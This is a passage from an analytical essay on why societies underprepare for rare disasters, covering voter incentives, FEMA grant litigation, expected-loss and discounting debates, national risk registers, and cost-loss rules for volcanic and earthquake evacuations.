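Some communities have tried to preserve the memory of past disasters. Hundreds of stone tablets along Japan's north-east coast carry tsunami warnings, many of them put up after the disasters of 1896 and 1933. The best known is at Aneyoshi, a hamlet in Iwate prefecture where only two people survived the 1896 tsunami and only four survived the one in 1933. The survivors moved uphill and set up a stone inscribed with a warning to their descendants not to build any homes below it. In 2011 the water stopped about 100 metres short of the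 stone, and every house in the hamlet survived.

At Yuriage, a port near Sendai, a stone from 1933 carried a warning to beware of a tsunami after an earthquake. More than 700 people died there in 2011, and many residents had believed that tsunamis did not reach the town.

Anyone in Aneyoshi can see whether a new house stands below the line, but people in Yuriage had to remember their stone's advice during an emergency. Aneyoshi also had higher ground close by and had lost nearly everyone twice in 37 years, so its residents might have stayed uphill without a stone. Other fishing families on this coast moved uphill after 1896 but drifted back to be near their boats, and the 1933 tsunami hit them again.

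### Votes for relief

The fading of public attention after a disaster would matter less if politicians acted quickly to pay for prevention. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether American presidents have an electoral reason to do so. They matched presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 counties with federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness in the three years before each election. They compared each county with itself over time, accounting for national swings, disaster damage and the governing party's previous vote.

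Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief spending. Raising that spending from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the party's vote share there by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, and the difference between the two effects was statistically significant.

Voters did not reward even prevention projects that began and ended within a single presidential term, which suggests that the problem is not just that a later president gets the credit for something like a flood wall. They rewarded relief only when it came as payments to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, and not when it paid for clearing debris or repairing public buildings. Voters may therefore be responding to money they receive personally more than to relief itself, and almost all prevention consists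 of shared goods such as levees and training.

Between 1985 and 2004, the U.S. federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimated the cost of this imbalance by comparing preparedness spending with later damage.

1. Spending 1% more on preparedness over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%.
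2. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so the saving was about $49 million.
3. The extra 1% cost about $6.7 million, so each dollar saved about $7.37 in a single cycle.
4. The protection lasts longer than that. With a 4% interest rate, and protection that wears out at 6% a year, the total saving is about $15.

Later researchers often quote the $15 without its margin of error, though the standard error in the first step gives a 95% range of roughly $3 to $27. The figure is also an average over projects the government chose to fund, and Healy and Malhotra acknowledge that the next project funded would probably save less.

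### Do voters dislike prevention?

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short asked Americans directly and got nearly the opposite answer (*The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, 2024). In a 2021 survey of 2,932 adults, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% preferred relief. Majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first. A second survey in 2023, when Covid-19 was less prominent, gave similar results.

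The researchers also described hypothetical governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on disasters. Spending more on prevention gained a governor 3.3 times as much support as spending more on relief.

People may not vote the way they answer surveys, so Gilens and colleagues looked for real votes. They found 11 comparable state referendums on disaster preparedness between 1990 and 2022. Voters passed nine of them (82%), when about eight would have passed at the 75% rate for such referendums in general. This is fair evidence that voters don't object to prevention, but not that they are especially keen on it.

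The two studies can both be right if voters like prevention but seldom hear about it. The survey told people exactly what each governor had done, whereas few voters in a real county know that a federal grant paid for a drainage project. Gilens and colleagues favour this explanation. It is probably incomplete, because the voters Healy and Malhotra studied also ignored public repairs after a disaster, which are much easier to notice than prevention.

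According to WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021), Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino also found that people oppose preparedness spending because they are unaware of its advantages or misunderstand them, not because they lack personal experience of disasters. When they asked people to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief, the median share for preparedness was 48%. The actual federal share from 1985 to 2010 was 3%.

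Politicians may also underestimate how much voters care about preparedness. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of research by Sarah Anderson, Rob DeLeo and Kristin Taylor, reports that state legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster. A legislator who believes this has little reason to advertise prevention, so voters still don't hear about it.

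### US prevention grants in court

Even after a legislature has approved money for prevention, the government may not spend it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) programme Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC) paid for projects such as flood walls and earthquake retrofits. It was the largest US source of competitive grants for reducing damage before a disaster, with more than $4.6 billion for 2020 to 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC)* (2026).

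FEMA ended the programme in April 2025, and a group of states sued in July. In December, federal judge Richard Stearns ruled the termination unlawful. Bloomberg Government's *FEMA's Gutting of Disaster Mitigation Program Ruled Unlawful* reports that the ruling also covered FEMA's decision to redirect the money to disaster relief, the kind of spending that Healy and Malhotra found voters reward.

FEMA did not restart the programme, so 22 states and the District of Columbia went back to court. On 6 March 2026 Stearns ordered the agency to act, but accepted that staff shortages and a change of leadership had contributed to the delay (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). FEMA then invited applications for $1 billion in grants, with a deadline of 23 July (FEMA, 2026). However, the December ruling neither obliges FEMA to award any particular grant nor prevents it from replacing BRIC with another programme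 (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

In a separate dispute, 25 states sued in July 2026 over hundreds of millions of dollars in preparedness and security grants. They accuse the Trump administration of withholding the money to make them change their policies on elections and immigration, according to CBS News' *25 states sue FEMA and DHS, accusing Trump administration of withholding funding* (2026).

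BRIC was slow even before FEMA ended it. By March 2025 the agency had awarded 1,245 grants worth about $2.5 billion, but it had paid out only $62 million and closed 37 grants. These figures come from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, as reported in Bureaucracy Times' *GAO Measured the Delay; A Judge Had Already Called It Illegal* (2026). Voters therefore had little chance to see finished projects, but the lawsuits show that many state politicians want prevention money, at least when the federal government provides most of it.

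### The tragedy of the uncommons

Floods return often enough for people to learn something from them, even if they later forget it. Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, argues that the rarest catastrophes pose a different problem, which he calls "the tragedy of the uncommons". In the tragedy of the commons, people overuse a shared resource such as a fishery, but they can see the damage and learn to cooperate. *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's summary of a lecture by Wiener, gives three reasons why societies neglect rare global disasters instead of learning from them.

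Wiener calls the lack of experience the "unavailability heuristic": people do not worry about what they cannot remember. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. If a disaster holds people's attention for A years and has a return period of R years, the Poisson formula gives the share of time in which they are paying attention:

1 − exp(−A/R)

If A is 25 years, roughly as in the Czech villages, people would be alert to a 1-in-100-year flood 22% of the time. They would be alert to an M7 eruption, which has a return period of 1,200 years, 2% of the time, and to a super-eruption 0.15% of the time. Better memorials could lengthen A, but hardly enough to keep people alert to a super-eruption.

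"Mass numbing" is the tendency, seen in the experiments about birds and refugees, to respond weakly to the number of victims. Supporters of the idea also often cite a 2007 study by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, in which people gave an average of $2.38 to help one named girl but $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated the study in 2023 and found no such effect. Nobody has tested how people respond to a real prospect of billions of deaths, so the premise that numbing occurs at that scale is an extrapolation.

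Wiener's third reason is "underdeterrence". The threat of a lawsuit makes a company careful only if the company could pay and courts would still exist to make it pay. A company worth $10 billion that risks causing $1 trillion of damage can lose at most 1% of that amount. This argument applies to dangers that people create, not to volcanic eruptions. It could apply to officials who fail to prepare for an eruption, but most people would probably survive even a super-eruption and could hold those officials responsible.

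Wiener also claims that experts worry more than the public about the rarest risks, while the public worries more about dangers it has experienced. The evidence for this is mixed. In Slovic's studies, the public feared nuclear power far more than experts did, although few people had lived through a nuclear accident. The public also cares about asteroid impacts, which are rarer still. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of Americans said monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, more than for any other task on the list. Pew did not ask experts the same question, so the survey does not show which group worries more.

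The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament does not settle the matter either, because the public's answers depended heavily on the format of the question. Wiener's claim may well hold for very large eruptions, which volcanologists complain that governments ignore, but it looks too simple as a general rule. Being able to picture an event probably matters as well as having experienced it, and films have made an asteroid impact much easier to picture than several failed harvests in a row.

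### Who pays for protection against a global event?

Even a government that understood a global risk perfectly would have a reason to spend too little on it. Protection against such a risk is what economists call a "public good", meaning that it benefits people whether or not they have paid for it. Suppose a network for monitoring volcanoes would cost $1 billion and save the world $4 billion in expected losses. A country that would suffer a tenth of those losses would gain $400 million, so it would not pay for the network alone. If no country's share is above 20%, none would gain more than $800 million, and no country would build it alone even though it is worth four times its cost.

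In general, a country that receives a share s of the benefit will pay alone only if the total benefit is more than 1/s times the cost. Countries can agree to share the cost, but each does better still if the others pay. This incentive is also the main obstacle to cutting emissions.

The public-good problem is milder when one rich country gains enough to act alone, as the United States does by paying for most of the search for dangerous asteroids. It is milder still for earthquakes, because a country that strengthens its buildings keeps nearly all the benefit. So it cannot explain weak building rules, or a government's failure to store food for its own population.

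Better forecasts sometimes make cooperation easier. In 2012 Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had groups of volunteers play a game in which they would all lose money unless their joint contributions reached a threshold. Groups that knew the threshold usually reached it, but groups that knew only a range for it almost never did, since no one could tell whether their own contribution would decide the outcome. Governments face similar uncertainty about the threshold at which the Atlantic overturning circulation would collapse.

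Expecting aid also weakens the motive to prepare. In Healy and Malhotra's data, federal relief rose from 11 cents per dollar of disaster damage before the 1988 election to 59 cents before the 2004 election. A hypothetical town could spend $100,000 to avoid $200,000 of expected damage. If outside relief would cover 11% of the damage, the project would save the town $178,000 of its own money, well above the project's cost. If relief would cover 59%, the town would save only $82,000, less than it spent.

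Real households seem to respond less sharply than this. Kousky, Erwann Michel-Kerjan and Paul Raschky (2018) found that federal grants reduced the amount of flood insurance people bought, but not the number of people who bought it. Relying on aid may even be a reasonable gamble in a local disaster, but it is a much worse one for a government that counts on foreign food after a very large eruption, because the donors' harvests may fail in the same year.

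## Weighing one catastrophe against another

A government with a limited budget has to decide how much to spend on eruptions, earthquakes and climate change. The usual starting point is the expected annual loss, which is the yearly probability of an event multiplied by the loss it would cause. This puts rare and frequent disasters into the same units. Economists disagree about how much to trust it for the largest disasters, and the main official American and British comparisons don't use it.

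### Expected annual loss

Corona, St. George and Stoffel, in *The next massive volcano eruption will cause climate chaos*, say that a repeat of Tambora's eruption would cost more than $3.6 trillion, and another $1.2 trillion in later years. With a return period of 1,200 years for M7 eruptions, the first figure gives

$3.6 trillion ÷ 1,200 = $3 billion a year

and the two together give $4 billion. (A shorter return period, such as the 625 years from ice cores, would nearly double both.)

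The two costs add up to the five-year loss in the worst case of a scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's, with the $3.6 trillion lost in the first year. Lloyd's (2024) modelled three levels of severity with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies. In the mildest, 5 centimetres of ash covers the area around the volcano, and the world loses $1.3 trillion of output over five years. The middle level has a metre of ash. The extreme level, modelled on Tambora, has 2 metres and a volcanic winter that ruins crops. In that case the world loses $4.8 trillion, or 0.7% of its output over the five years.

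Lloyd's *Counting the economic cost* estimates the chance of heavy ashfall in each of 277 cities from the number of active volcanoes nearby and the ashfall from three past eruptions. It also rates the quality of each city's buildings and its ability to recover. Its worldwide total assumes that the volcano is in the United States, so the result might be quite different for an eruption in Indonesia.

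Lloyd's also gives an expected loss of $14 billion. This is the average loss across the three levels, $1.6 trillion, multiplied by the probability of the scenario, which must therefore be about 0.9%. Its *Research methodology* calls the $14 billion an "average annual loss" but defines the probability as the chance within five years, so the yearly figure is $2.8 billion.

This figure is close to $3 billion only by coincidence. An average of $1.6 trillion is so near the bottom of the range that the extreme level can have a weight of only about a tenth. The extreme level would then occur at most roughly once in 5,000 years, far less often than M7 eruptions do worldwide. The choice of an American volcano may explain the difference.

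Lloyd's counts lost output but not deaths, which could matter more. *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2012) values preventing one expected death at about $9 million, based on what Americans spend to avoid other risks. If an eruption killed 100,000 people, the usual estimate for Tambora, this would add $0.9 trillion to the loss, or an expected $750 million a year. Corona and colleagues think Tambora's death toll was probably in the tens of millions. Even 10 million deaths would add $90 trillion, or $75 billion a year. The estimate therefore depends far more on how many people would starve than on the exact return period.

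Climate change does not fit the formula, because it is already happening and has no yearly probability. Economists instead estimate the damage in each future year with and without a policy. Comparing outcomes with and without a policy is better for the other two hazards as well. Viscusi and Zeckhauser recommend reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further equals the benefit. If food reserves and better warnings could cut the cost of a Tambora-sized eruption by 5%, they would be worth up to $150 million a year, given the estimated loss of $3 billion a year. A much larger expected loss would not justify any spending on protection if nobody could reduce it.

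### Discounting the future

Economists usually give a future loss less weight than the same loss today. At a continuous discount rate r, a loss L in T years has a present value of L × exp(−rT). An expected loss of L every year, forever, has a present value of L/r.

| | Present value at 1% | Present value at 5% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss of $3 billion every year | $300 billion | $60 billion | 5 |
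| Single loss of $3.6 trillion in 100 years | $1.3 trillion | $24 billion | 55 |

An eruption or earthquake could happen this year, so much of the risk lies in the near future, where discounting has little effect. At 5%, half the present value of a constant yearly risk comes from the next 14 years. Today's emissions do most of their damage much later, so a high discount rate reduces the case for cutting them far more than the case for preparing for an eruption. (Climate damage has already begun and will continue for centuries, so it falls somewhere between the two rows of the table.)

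Much of the argument over climate policy has been about this rate. The Stern Review, which the economist Nicholas Stern led for the British government in 2006, used about 1.4%, while the American economist William Nordhaus preferred around 4 to 5%. A loss 100 years away counts for 13 to 37 times as much at Stern's rate as at Nordhaus's. Part of the disagreement is ethical, because Stern thinks it wrong to give people less weight merely for being born later. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) treats this question as a choice for policymakers, with no single correct answer.

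### Weitzman and Nordhaus on fat tails

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that the expected loss from climate change might have no upper limit. His argument combines two assumptions. One is that climate damage has a fat tail, because scientists have too little data to rule out extreme warming. The other is that an extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are, without limit as their consumption approaches zero. If that value rises fast enough compared with the fall in probability, the average over all outcomes is infinite. (The infinite quantity is a loss of welfare, since nobody can lose more money than they have.)

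A simplified example shows how this happens. Suppose consumption in the distant future is equally likely to be anything from zero to today's level, which is much gloomier than any serious forecast. Let C be consumption as a share of today's, and let an extra dollar be worth 1/C². Average consumption is 50% of today's, but the average value of an extra dollar is infinite. If a floor keeps consumption from falling below 1% of today's level, the average value is 199 times what a dollar is worth today. If the floor is 0.1%, it is 1,999 times. The result therefore depends on what happens below 1% of today's level, even though the chance of consumption falling that far without a floor is one in a hundred.

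Weitzman concluded that a cost-benefit analysis of climate policy depends heavily on what the analyst assumes about the worst outcomes, and that there is little evidence to guide those assumptions. He did not recommend that people give up almost everything now to make the future slightly safer, though the argument implies this if taken literally.

Nordhaus replied in a 2009 paper and in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011). He pointed out that the result is infinite only if the tail is fat enough and the value of a dollar rises without limit. People do not behave as if it did, since they accept small risks of death for minor conveniences. The same reasoning would apply to asteroids and every other remote threat to civilisation, and nobody can spend everything on each of them. In Nordhaus's own model of the climate and the economy, disaster required very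 high climate sensitivity, steeply rising damage and a failure to respond. He expected people to see dangerous warming coming and cut emissions.

Nordhaus is right that an infinite expected loss should not guide policy, but his confidence in a timely response is harder to share, given how slowly governments have cut emissions so far. Weitzman's more modest conclusion also holds, because although setting a floor makes the expected loss finite, moving that floor from 1% to 0.1% still changes the answer tenfold. Martin and Pindyck avoid the problem by assuming that "catastrophes cannot be too fat-tailed".

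### Why catastrophes cannot be assessed one at a time

A government that assesses each catastrophe separately can choose badly even if it knows every cost and benefit exactly. Martin and Pindyck give a simple example in which two catastrophes will certainly strike on the same future date, each halving consumption. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption both now and on that date. Consumption now is 1, and welfare at each date is −1/C, where C is consumption, so a total closer to zero is better.

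1. With neither policy, consumption is 1 now and 0.25 later. Total welfare is −1 − 4 = −5.
2. With one policy, consumption is 0.65 now and 0.325 later. Total welfare is −1.54 − 3.08 = −4.62.
3. With both policies, consumption is 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.42 at both dates. Total welfare is −2.37 − 2.37, or about −4.73.

Averting either catastrophe alone would be worth up to 40% of consumption, so each policy, at a cost of 35%, passes a cost-benefit test on its own. But the best choice is to adopt only one. Paying for the first policy leaves people poorer, so they feel any further sacrifice more. The second policy is then worth only 33% of their remaining consumption, which is less than the 35% it would cost.

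This problem arises only when policies are large enough, individually or together, to change how rich a society is, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis is fine for a network of volcano monitors.

Martin and Pindyck then apply a fuller model to seven catastrophes, which strike at random and reduce consumption permanently. The table shows their rough figures, converted here from rates to average intervals and losses. "Risk aversion" measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. The last two columns show the share of consumption that averting each catastrophe would be worth, and whether the best combination of policies would avert it.

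| Catastrophe | Average interval (years) | Average loss | Cost of averting it | Worth at risk aversion of 2 | Worth at risk aversion of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very severe epidemic | 50 | 17% | 2% | 15.9% (avert) | 30.9% (avert) |
| Climate catastrophe | 250 | 20% | 4% | 4.8% (accept) | 18.0% (avert) |
| Nuclear terrorism | 25 | 6% | 3% | 8.6% (avert) | 14.1% (avert) |
| Bioterrorism | 25 | 3% | 3% | 4.7% (avert) | 7.9% (accept) |
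| Floods | 6 | 1% | 2% | 6.1% (avert) | 9.6% (avert) |
| Storms | 7 | 1% | 2% | 5.1% (avert) | 8.2% (accept) |
| Earthquakes | 33 | 1% | 1% | 1.1% (accept) | 2.0% (accept) |

Each of the seven catastrophes is worth averting on its own at either level of risk aversion, but the best combination to avert never includes all seven. Greater risk aversion adds the climate catastrophe to that combination because it is the most severe, though not the most frequent.

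Martin and Pindyck call these numbers "speculative and largely illustrative". For example, they kept the probability of a climate catastrophe constant, although they think it is more likely to rise. Their result for earthquakes concerns a policy that prevents all earthquake damage and costs 1% of consumption forever. It is not an argument against building rules, which can be limited to the most dangerous places.

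Eruptions are not among the seven. If super-eruptions occurred once every 17,000 years on average and reduced consumption by an average of 20%, preventing them would be worth about 0.07% of consumption in the same model at a risk aversion of 2, and 0.4% at 4. Even 0.07% of world consumption is tens of billions of dollars a year. These estimates are probably too high because consumption never recovers in the model. Nobody can prevent an eruption, but the estimates suggest that a cheap measure could be worthwhile if it removed even a small part of the harm.

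### The American assessment

A US law of December 2022 requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA to coordinate an assessment of the largest risks (US Government, *Assessment of global catastrophic risk*, 2022). The research organisation RAND prepared the resulting report. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers supervolcanoes, climate change, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, pandemics and artificial intelligence over the next 30 years, but not earthquakes.

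Willis and colleagues compared the six hazards by how far the harm from each would spread and how good the evidence was. They decided against ranking them by probability because they had little evidence for some of the estimates and thought a ranking would hide important differences between natural events, such as eruptions, and dangers that depend on human decisions. The worldwide effects of a super-eruption are near the "global" end of their chart, while the local effects are more regional and rest on better evidence.

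The assessment puts the return period of a super-eruption at about 15,000 years, which means a 0.2% chance in 30 years. It rates 2°C of warming as likely, and as catastrophic for some regions but not for the world. It puts the chance of more than 4°C below 1%. That figure is plausible for the next 30 years but looks low for 2100, since current policies already lead to about 2.8°C and climate sensitivity could be well above the central estimate.

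The assessment concentrates on super-eruptions, so it gives little attention to VEI 7 eruptions, which are more likely. According to a footnote, these occur once or twice every 1,000 years, which implies a 3 to 6% chance of one in 30 years. They would do less damage than a super-eruption, but Willis and colleagues expect them at least to disrupt economies and climate across a region.

Not ranking the hazards avoids false precision, but officials still have to divide up a budget. Willis and colleagues recommend more research where evidence is poor and detailed plans where it is good. This advice is sensible, but it could delay protection against the least understood hazards, even when that protection is cheap.

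### The British risk register

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, scores each risk for likelihood and impact. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines likelihood as the chance of an event within five years, or two years for malicious acts such as terrorism. The guide's list of the most significant risks includes pandemics, power cuts, cyber attacks, floods and heatwaves, but not eruptions or earthquakes. Leaving out earthquakes makes sense because Britain has no large ones.

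Climate change has no score of its own on the register. The government treats it as a "chronic" risk, one that does damage over many years. It left such risks out of an earlier edition to make the register more useful to emergency planners. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 of them separately. Officials must consider how chronic risks worsen sudden ones, so climate change still affects the register through floods and heat. But the government never directly compares climate change with an eruption, because the two documents use different methods.

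Eruptions can nevertheless rank quite high in British assessments. Staffordshire Prepared's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026), a local register with the same likelihood bands, gives a volcanic eruption a 5–25% chance and a medium impact, and an earthquake less than 0.2% and a very low impact. But in British planning an eruption usually means an ash cloud from Iceland. The UK Government's *Volcanic eruption*, from an earlier edition of the national register, describes a scenario of disrupted flights. The Department for Transport's *Transport hazard summary* gives a 20% chance of an ash plume over northern Europe in any ten years, or about 11% in five, which is within Staffordshire's band. A register can therefore list "volcanic eruption" without covering failed harvests.

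Britain added volcanic eruptions to its national risk register only after ash from Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland grounded flights in 2010. One of the two scenarios it added was based on the gas-rich Laki eruption in Iceland in 1783–84, and officials ranked that scenario among their three highest-priority natural hazards.

There seems to be no published survey of which countries include very large eruptions in their registers. Anyone conducting one would also have to check how each country defines an eruption.

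### Short horizons and cut-offs

The same hazard can rank differently depending on the period a register covers. The table applies the British likelihood bands, with Staffordshire's names for them, to eruptions worldwide.

| Period | M7 eruption (return period 1,200 years) | Super-eruption (17,000 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.4% (low) | 0.03% (very low) |
| 30 years | 2.5% (medium) | 0.2% (very low) |
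| 100 years | 8% (high) | 0.6% (low) |

A longer period would change how the hazards compare, because probabilities cannot exceed 100% and the top band starts at 25%. Over a century, M7 eruptions would move up two bands, while floods and heatwaves would stay in the top band. The lowest band has no lower limit, so a super-eruption at 0.03% is in the same band as an event six times as likely.

Likelihood cut-offs can remove rare hazards from planning altogether. British planners prepare for a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which leaves out "highly unlikely extremes". They cannot plan in detail for everything, and the government also prepares for consequences that many emergencies share, such as the loss of essential services. But stockpiles for a short emergency would do little against two years of poor harvests worldwide.

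Regulators set very different cut-offs for different purposes. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive a 1-in-200-year loss, ordinary building rules often use a 475-year earthquake, and British nuclear sites must withstand natural hazards with a return period of 10,000 years. An M7 eruption is too rare for the first two standards but well within the third. *Four Global Catastrophic Risks* similarly points out that regulators routinely require protection against less damaging events that are as rare as its four examples, which have return periods of at most a few hundred years.

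### Does climate change crowd out rarer hazards?

Some people fear that climate change takes attention away from rarer dangers. Officials and journalists have limited time, and psychologists such as Elke Weber have suggested that people have a "finite pool of worry", so concern about one danger reduces concern about another.

Trends in research may not support this, because research on natural hazards can grow even as its share of all studies falls. Early studies of global catastrophes concentrated on natural hazards, but the focus moved to climate change around 2010 and to artificial intelligence in the past decade. The total number of studies also grew, from about 10 in 2010 to about 150 in 2023. If, for example, natural hazards were the subject of eight of the 10 studies in 2010 and 15 of the 150 in 2023, their share would have dropped from 80% to 10% while the number of studies on them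 nearly doubled.

The Covid-19 pandemic let researchers test the theory. Darrick Evensen and colleagues (2021) found that concern about climate change in Britain hardly fell during the first months of the pandemic. Matthew Sisco and colleagues (2023) found that as people's attention to Covid-19 rose, their attention to climate change fell, but their worry about it did not. Attention therefore seems more limited than worry. But both studies tested whether a sudden emergency displaces climate change in people's minds, so they are only indirect evidence about whether climate change displaces eruptions.

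Asteroids are a counterexample to the simplest version of the claim. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) has chapters on both catastrophic climate change and asteroids. Willis and colleagues estimate that an asteroid large enough to devastate a country strikes about every 100,000 years, so it is several times rarer than a super-eruption.

Spending on climate change could still crowd out other protection for a sound economic reason. In Martin and Pindyck's model, paying for one large policy raises the benefit-cost ratio, measured in welfare, that the next policy must reach to be worthwhile. If risk aversion is 2, averting the climate catastrophe raises the required ratio from 1 to 1.05, which would rule out very few volcano projects. If risk aversion is 4, the required ratio rises to 1.8, which would rule out many more.

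Climate research also helps with eruptions directly. Volcanologists use ice cores and climate models to work out the effects of past eruptions, and Corona and colleagues want researchers to study how volcanic cooling would interact with global warming. Nobody seems to have tested crowding out directly by checking whether spending on volcanoes falls when spending on climate change rises. In Britain, at least, recent emergencies seem to compete with volcanoes for official attention more than climate change does. The 2026 guide cites Covid-19, the 2025 power cuts in Spain and Portugal and the global computer failure of July 2024 as reasons for its current priorities.

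## Warnings, false alarms and the cost of acting on a small probability

Governments use budgets and risk registers to plan for dangers years ahead, but when a volcano or fault shows unusual activity, officials must weigh a similar trade-off within days, usually when the probability of disaster is low. If they evacuate, they will most likely disrupt thousands of lives for nothing, but if they wait for certainty, they may act too late.

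### When a warning is worth acting on

Suppose that acting costs C and would avoid a loss of L if the disaster happened. If its probability is p, acting saves p × L on average, so it pays when

p > C ÷ L

This is the cost-loss rule. Campi Flegrei, a volcanic caldera on the western side of Naples, provides some real numbers. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Campi Flegrei, with the escape plan the 76,000 inhabitants of Pozzuoli welcomed* puts the cost of an evacuation at €65 per person per day, or about €150 million a month for Pozzuoli, the town at the centre of the caldera. That is €1,950 per person. Suppose an eruption would kill one in ten residents if they stayed, and the government values preventing a death at €3 million. Evacuation then avoids an average loss of €300,000 per resident, so a month away is worthwhile if the chance of an eruption in that month is above

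€1,950 ÷ €300,000 = 0.65%

If lost work and trade doubled the cost, the threshold would be 1.3%. If the eruption would kill half the residents, it would fall to 0.13%.

Officials who follow this rule will order many evacuations that turn out to be false alarms. If the probability of an eruption were exactly 0.65% each time, only about one evacuation in 150 would be followed by an eruption. An evacuation with no eruption is therefore poor evidence that the decision was wrong.

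Woo developed this approach for volcanoes in *Probabilistic criteria for volcano evacuation decisions* (2008), and Marzocchi and Woo (2009) extended it to Vesuvius and Campi Flegrei. *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support* (2023), which covers the volcanic field under Auckland, New Zealand, expresses the threshold as a person's own chance of dying. It uses 0.826%, while the equivalent in the Pozzuoli example is 0.065%. The threshold is the cost per person divided by the value of a life, so the difference comes entirely from those two assumptions. Governments would do better to debate them before a crisis begins.

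The rule also leaves out the option of waiting another day for better evidence. How long officials can wait depends on how long an evacuation takes. Italy's plan for Campi Flegrei allows 72 hours to move half a million people, so officials would have to start at least three days before an eruption, when the signs may still be ambiguous.

### A hundredfold increase in earthquake risk

Some small earthquakes turn out to be foreshocks of a large one, so a burst of them raises the odds. But the normal odds for a single day are extremely low. If a fault produces a large earthquake every 200 years on average, the chance on any given day is

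1 ÷ (200 × 365) ≈ 0.0014%

If a warning signal multiplies the daily probability of a large earthquake by 100, from 0.0014% to 0.14%, there is still a 99.86% chance that no large earthquake will happen that day. A hundredfold increase brings the daily probability to 1% only where large earthquakes happen, on average, at least once every 27 years.

A seismologist can therefore truthfully tell people that the danger is a hundred times greater than usual and that an earthquake is still very unlikely, but either statement alone would mislead them. When the chance of an earthquake is 0.14% a day, evacuating a city is hard to justify, but checking emergency supplies or moving out of a dangerously weak building may well be worthwhile.

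### Four volcanic crises

Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia had shown signs of unrest for a year when it erupted on 13 November 1985. A hazard map published that October showed the town of Armero in the path of mudflows, and critics called it alarmist. The eruption was fairly small, but it melted part of the summit's ice cap. The mudflows took about two and a half hours to reach Armero, which had high ground within walking distance, but about 23,000 people died, most of them in the town.

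The volcanologist Barry Voight concluded in 1990 that the authorities had been unwilling to bear the cost of an early evacuation or a false alarm. That cost was considerable for a long evacuation but tiny for the last night alone. Suppose a night on the hillside cost $20 a person, the mudflow would kill 70% of those who stayed, and the government valued a life at only $100,000. Leaving would then have been worthwhile if the chance of a mudflow that night was above 0.03%, and ash was already falling on the town that afternoon.

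At Pinatubo in the Philippines, the first steam explosions came on 2 April 1991, ten weeks before the main eruption. Philippine and American scientists set up instruments, introduced a five-level alert scale and showed officials a video of what volcanic flows do to people and towns. As the signs strengthened, officials widened the evacuation zone in steps from 10 to 40 kilometres. The scientists' agencies estimate that the evacuations saved at least 5,000 lives. Several hundred people still died, many of them when roofs collapsed under wet ash. The decision to evacuate was easier than most because the unrest escalated clearly and officials could begin with a small zone.

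La Soufrière, a volcano on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, began to produce steam explosions in July 1976. In August officials evacuated more than 70,000 people and kept most of them away for over three months, but no major eruption followed. Scientists quarrelled in public over whether fresh magma was rising, and one team had mistaken old material in the ash for new volcanic glass. But in 1902 an eruption on nearby Martinique had killed nearly 30,000 people in a town that officials had not evacuated. Thea Hincks and colleagues (2014) re-examined the evidence available in 1976 with a statistical model and found that it would have supported the decision to evacuate, although the evacuation is remembered as a blunder, mainly because the feared eruption never came.

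At Long Valley in California, the site of a super-eruption about 760,000 years ago, strong earthquakes and rising ground led the USGS to issue a notice of potential volcanic hazard in May 1982. The notice was the lowest of three levels, and nobody had to leave. Residents of the resort town of Mammoth Lakes learned of it from a newspaper, and many blamed the agency for damaging tourism and house prices. Voters later removed county officials who had backed a second road out of town. The county built the road anyway and named it the Mammoth Scenic Loop. Richard Bernknopf and colleagues found in 1990 that the notices had affected property investment but not the number of visitors.

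Officials at Long Valley suffered politically for issuing a mild warning that the evidence justified, and officials in Colombia had feared similar consequences. The cost-loss rule adds up costs and benefits for society as a whole, but the person deciding may care more about being blamed.

### How often alert levels rise in time

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often warnings work, because people remember the dramatic successes and failures. *An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises* (Winson, Costa and colleagues, 2014) examined 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes. Most alert levels describe a volcano's state without explicitly forecasting an eruption, but officials use them to close areas and order evacuations.

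Winson and colleagues classed 75 of the 194 eruptions (39%) as missed and judged only 19% of alerts accurate. The share of accurate alerts rises to 55% if every alert for unrest that ended without an eruption counts as appropriate.

The higher figure is fairer because the cost-loss rule implies that many good warnings will not be followed by an eruption. But it is also too generous, because an observatory that raised the alert at every tremor would score well. A better test would give each alert a probability and check whether eruptions followed about that often. Winson and colleagues also recommend probabilistic methods, as well as at least medium-level monitoring at more volcanoes. They found that the broader success rate was improving over time.

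### L'Aquila

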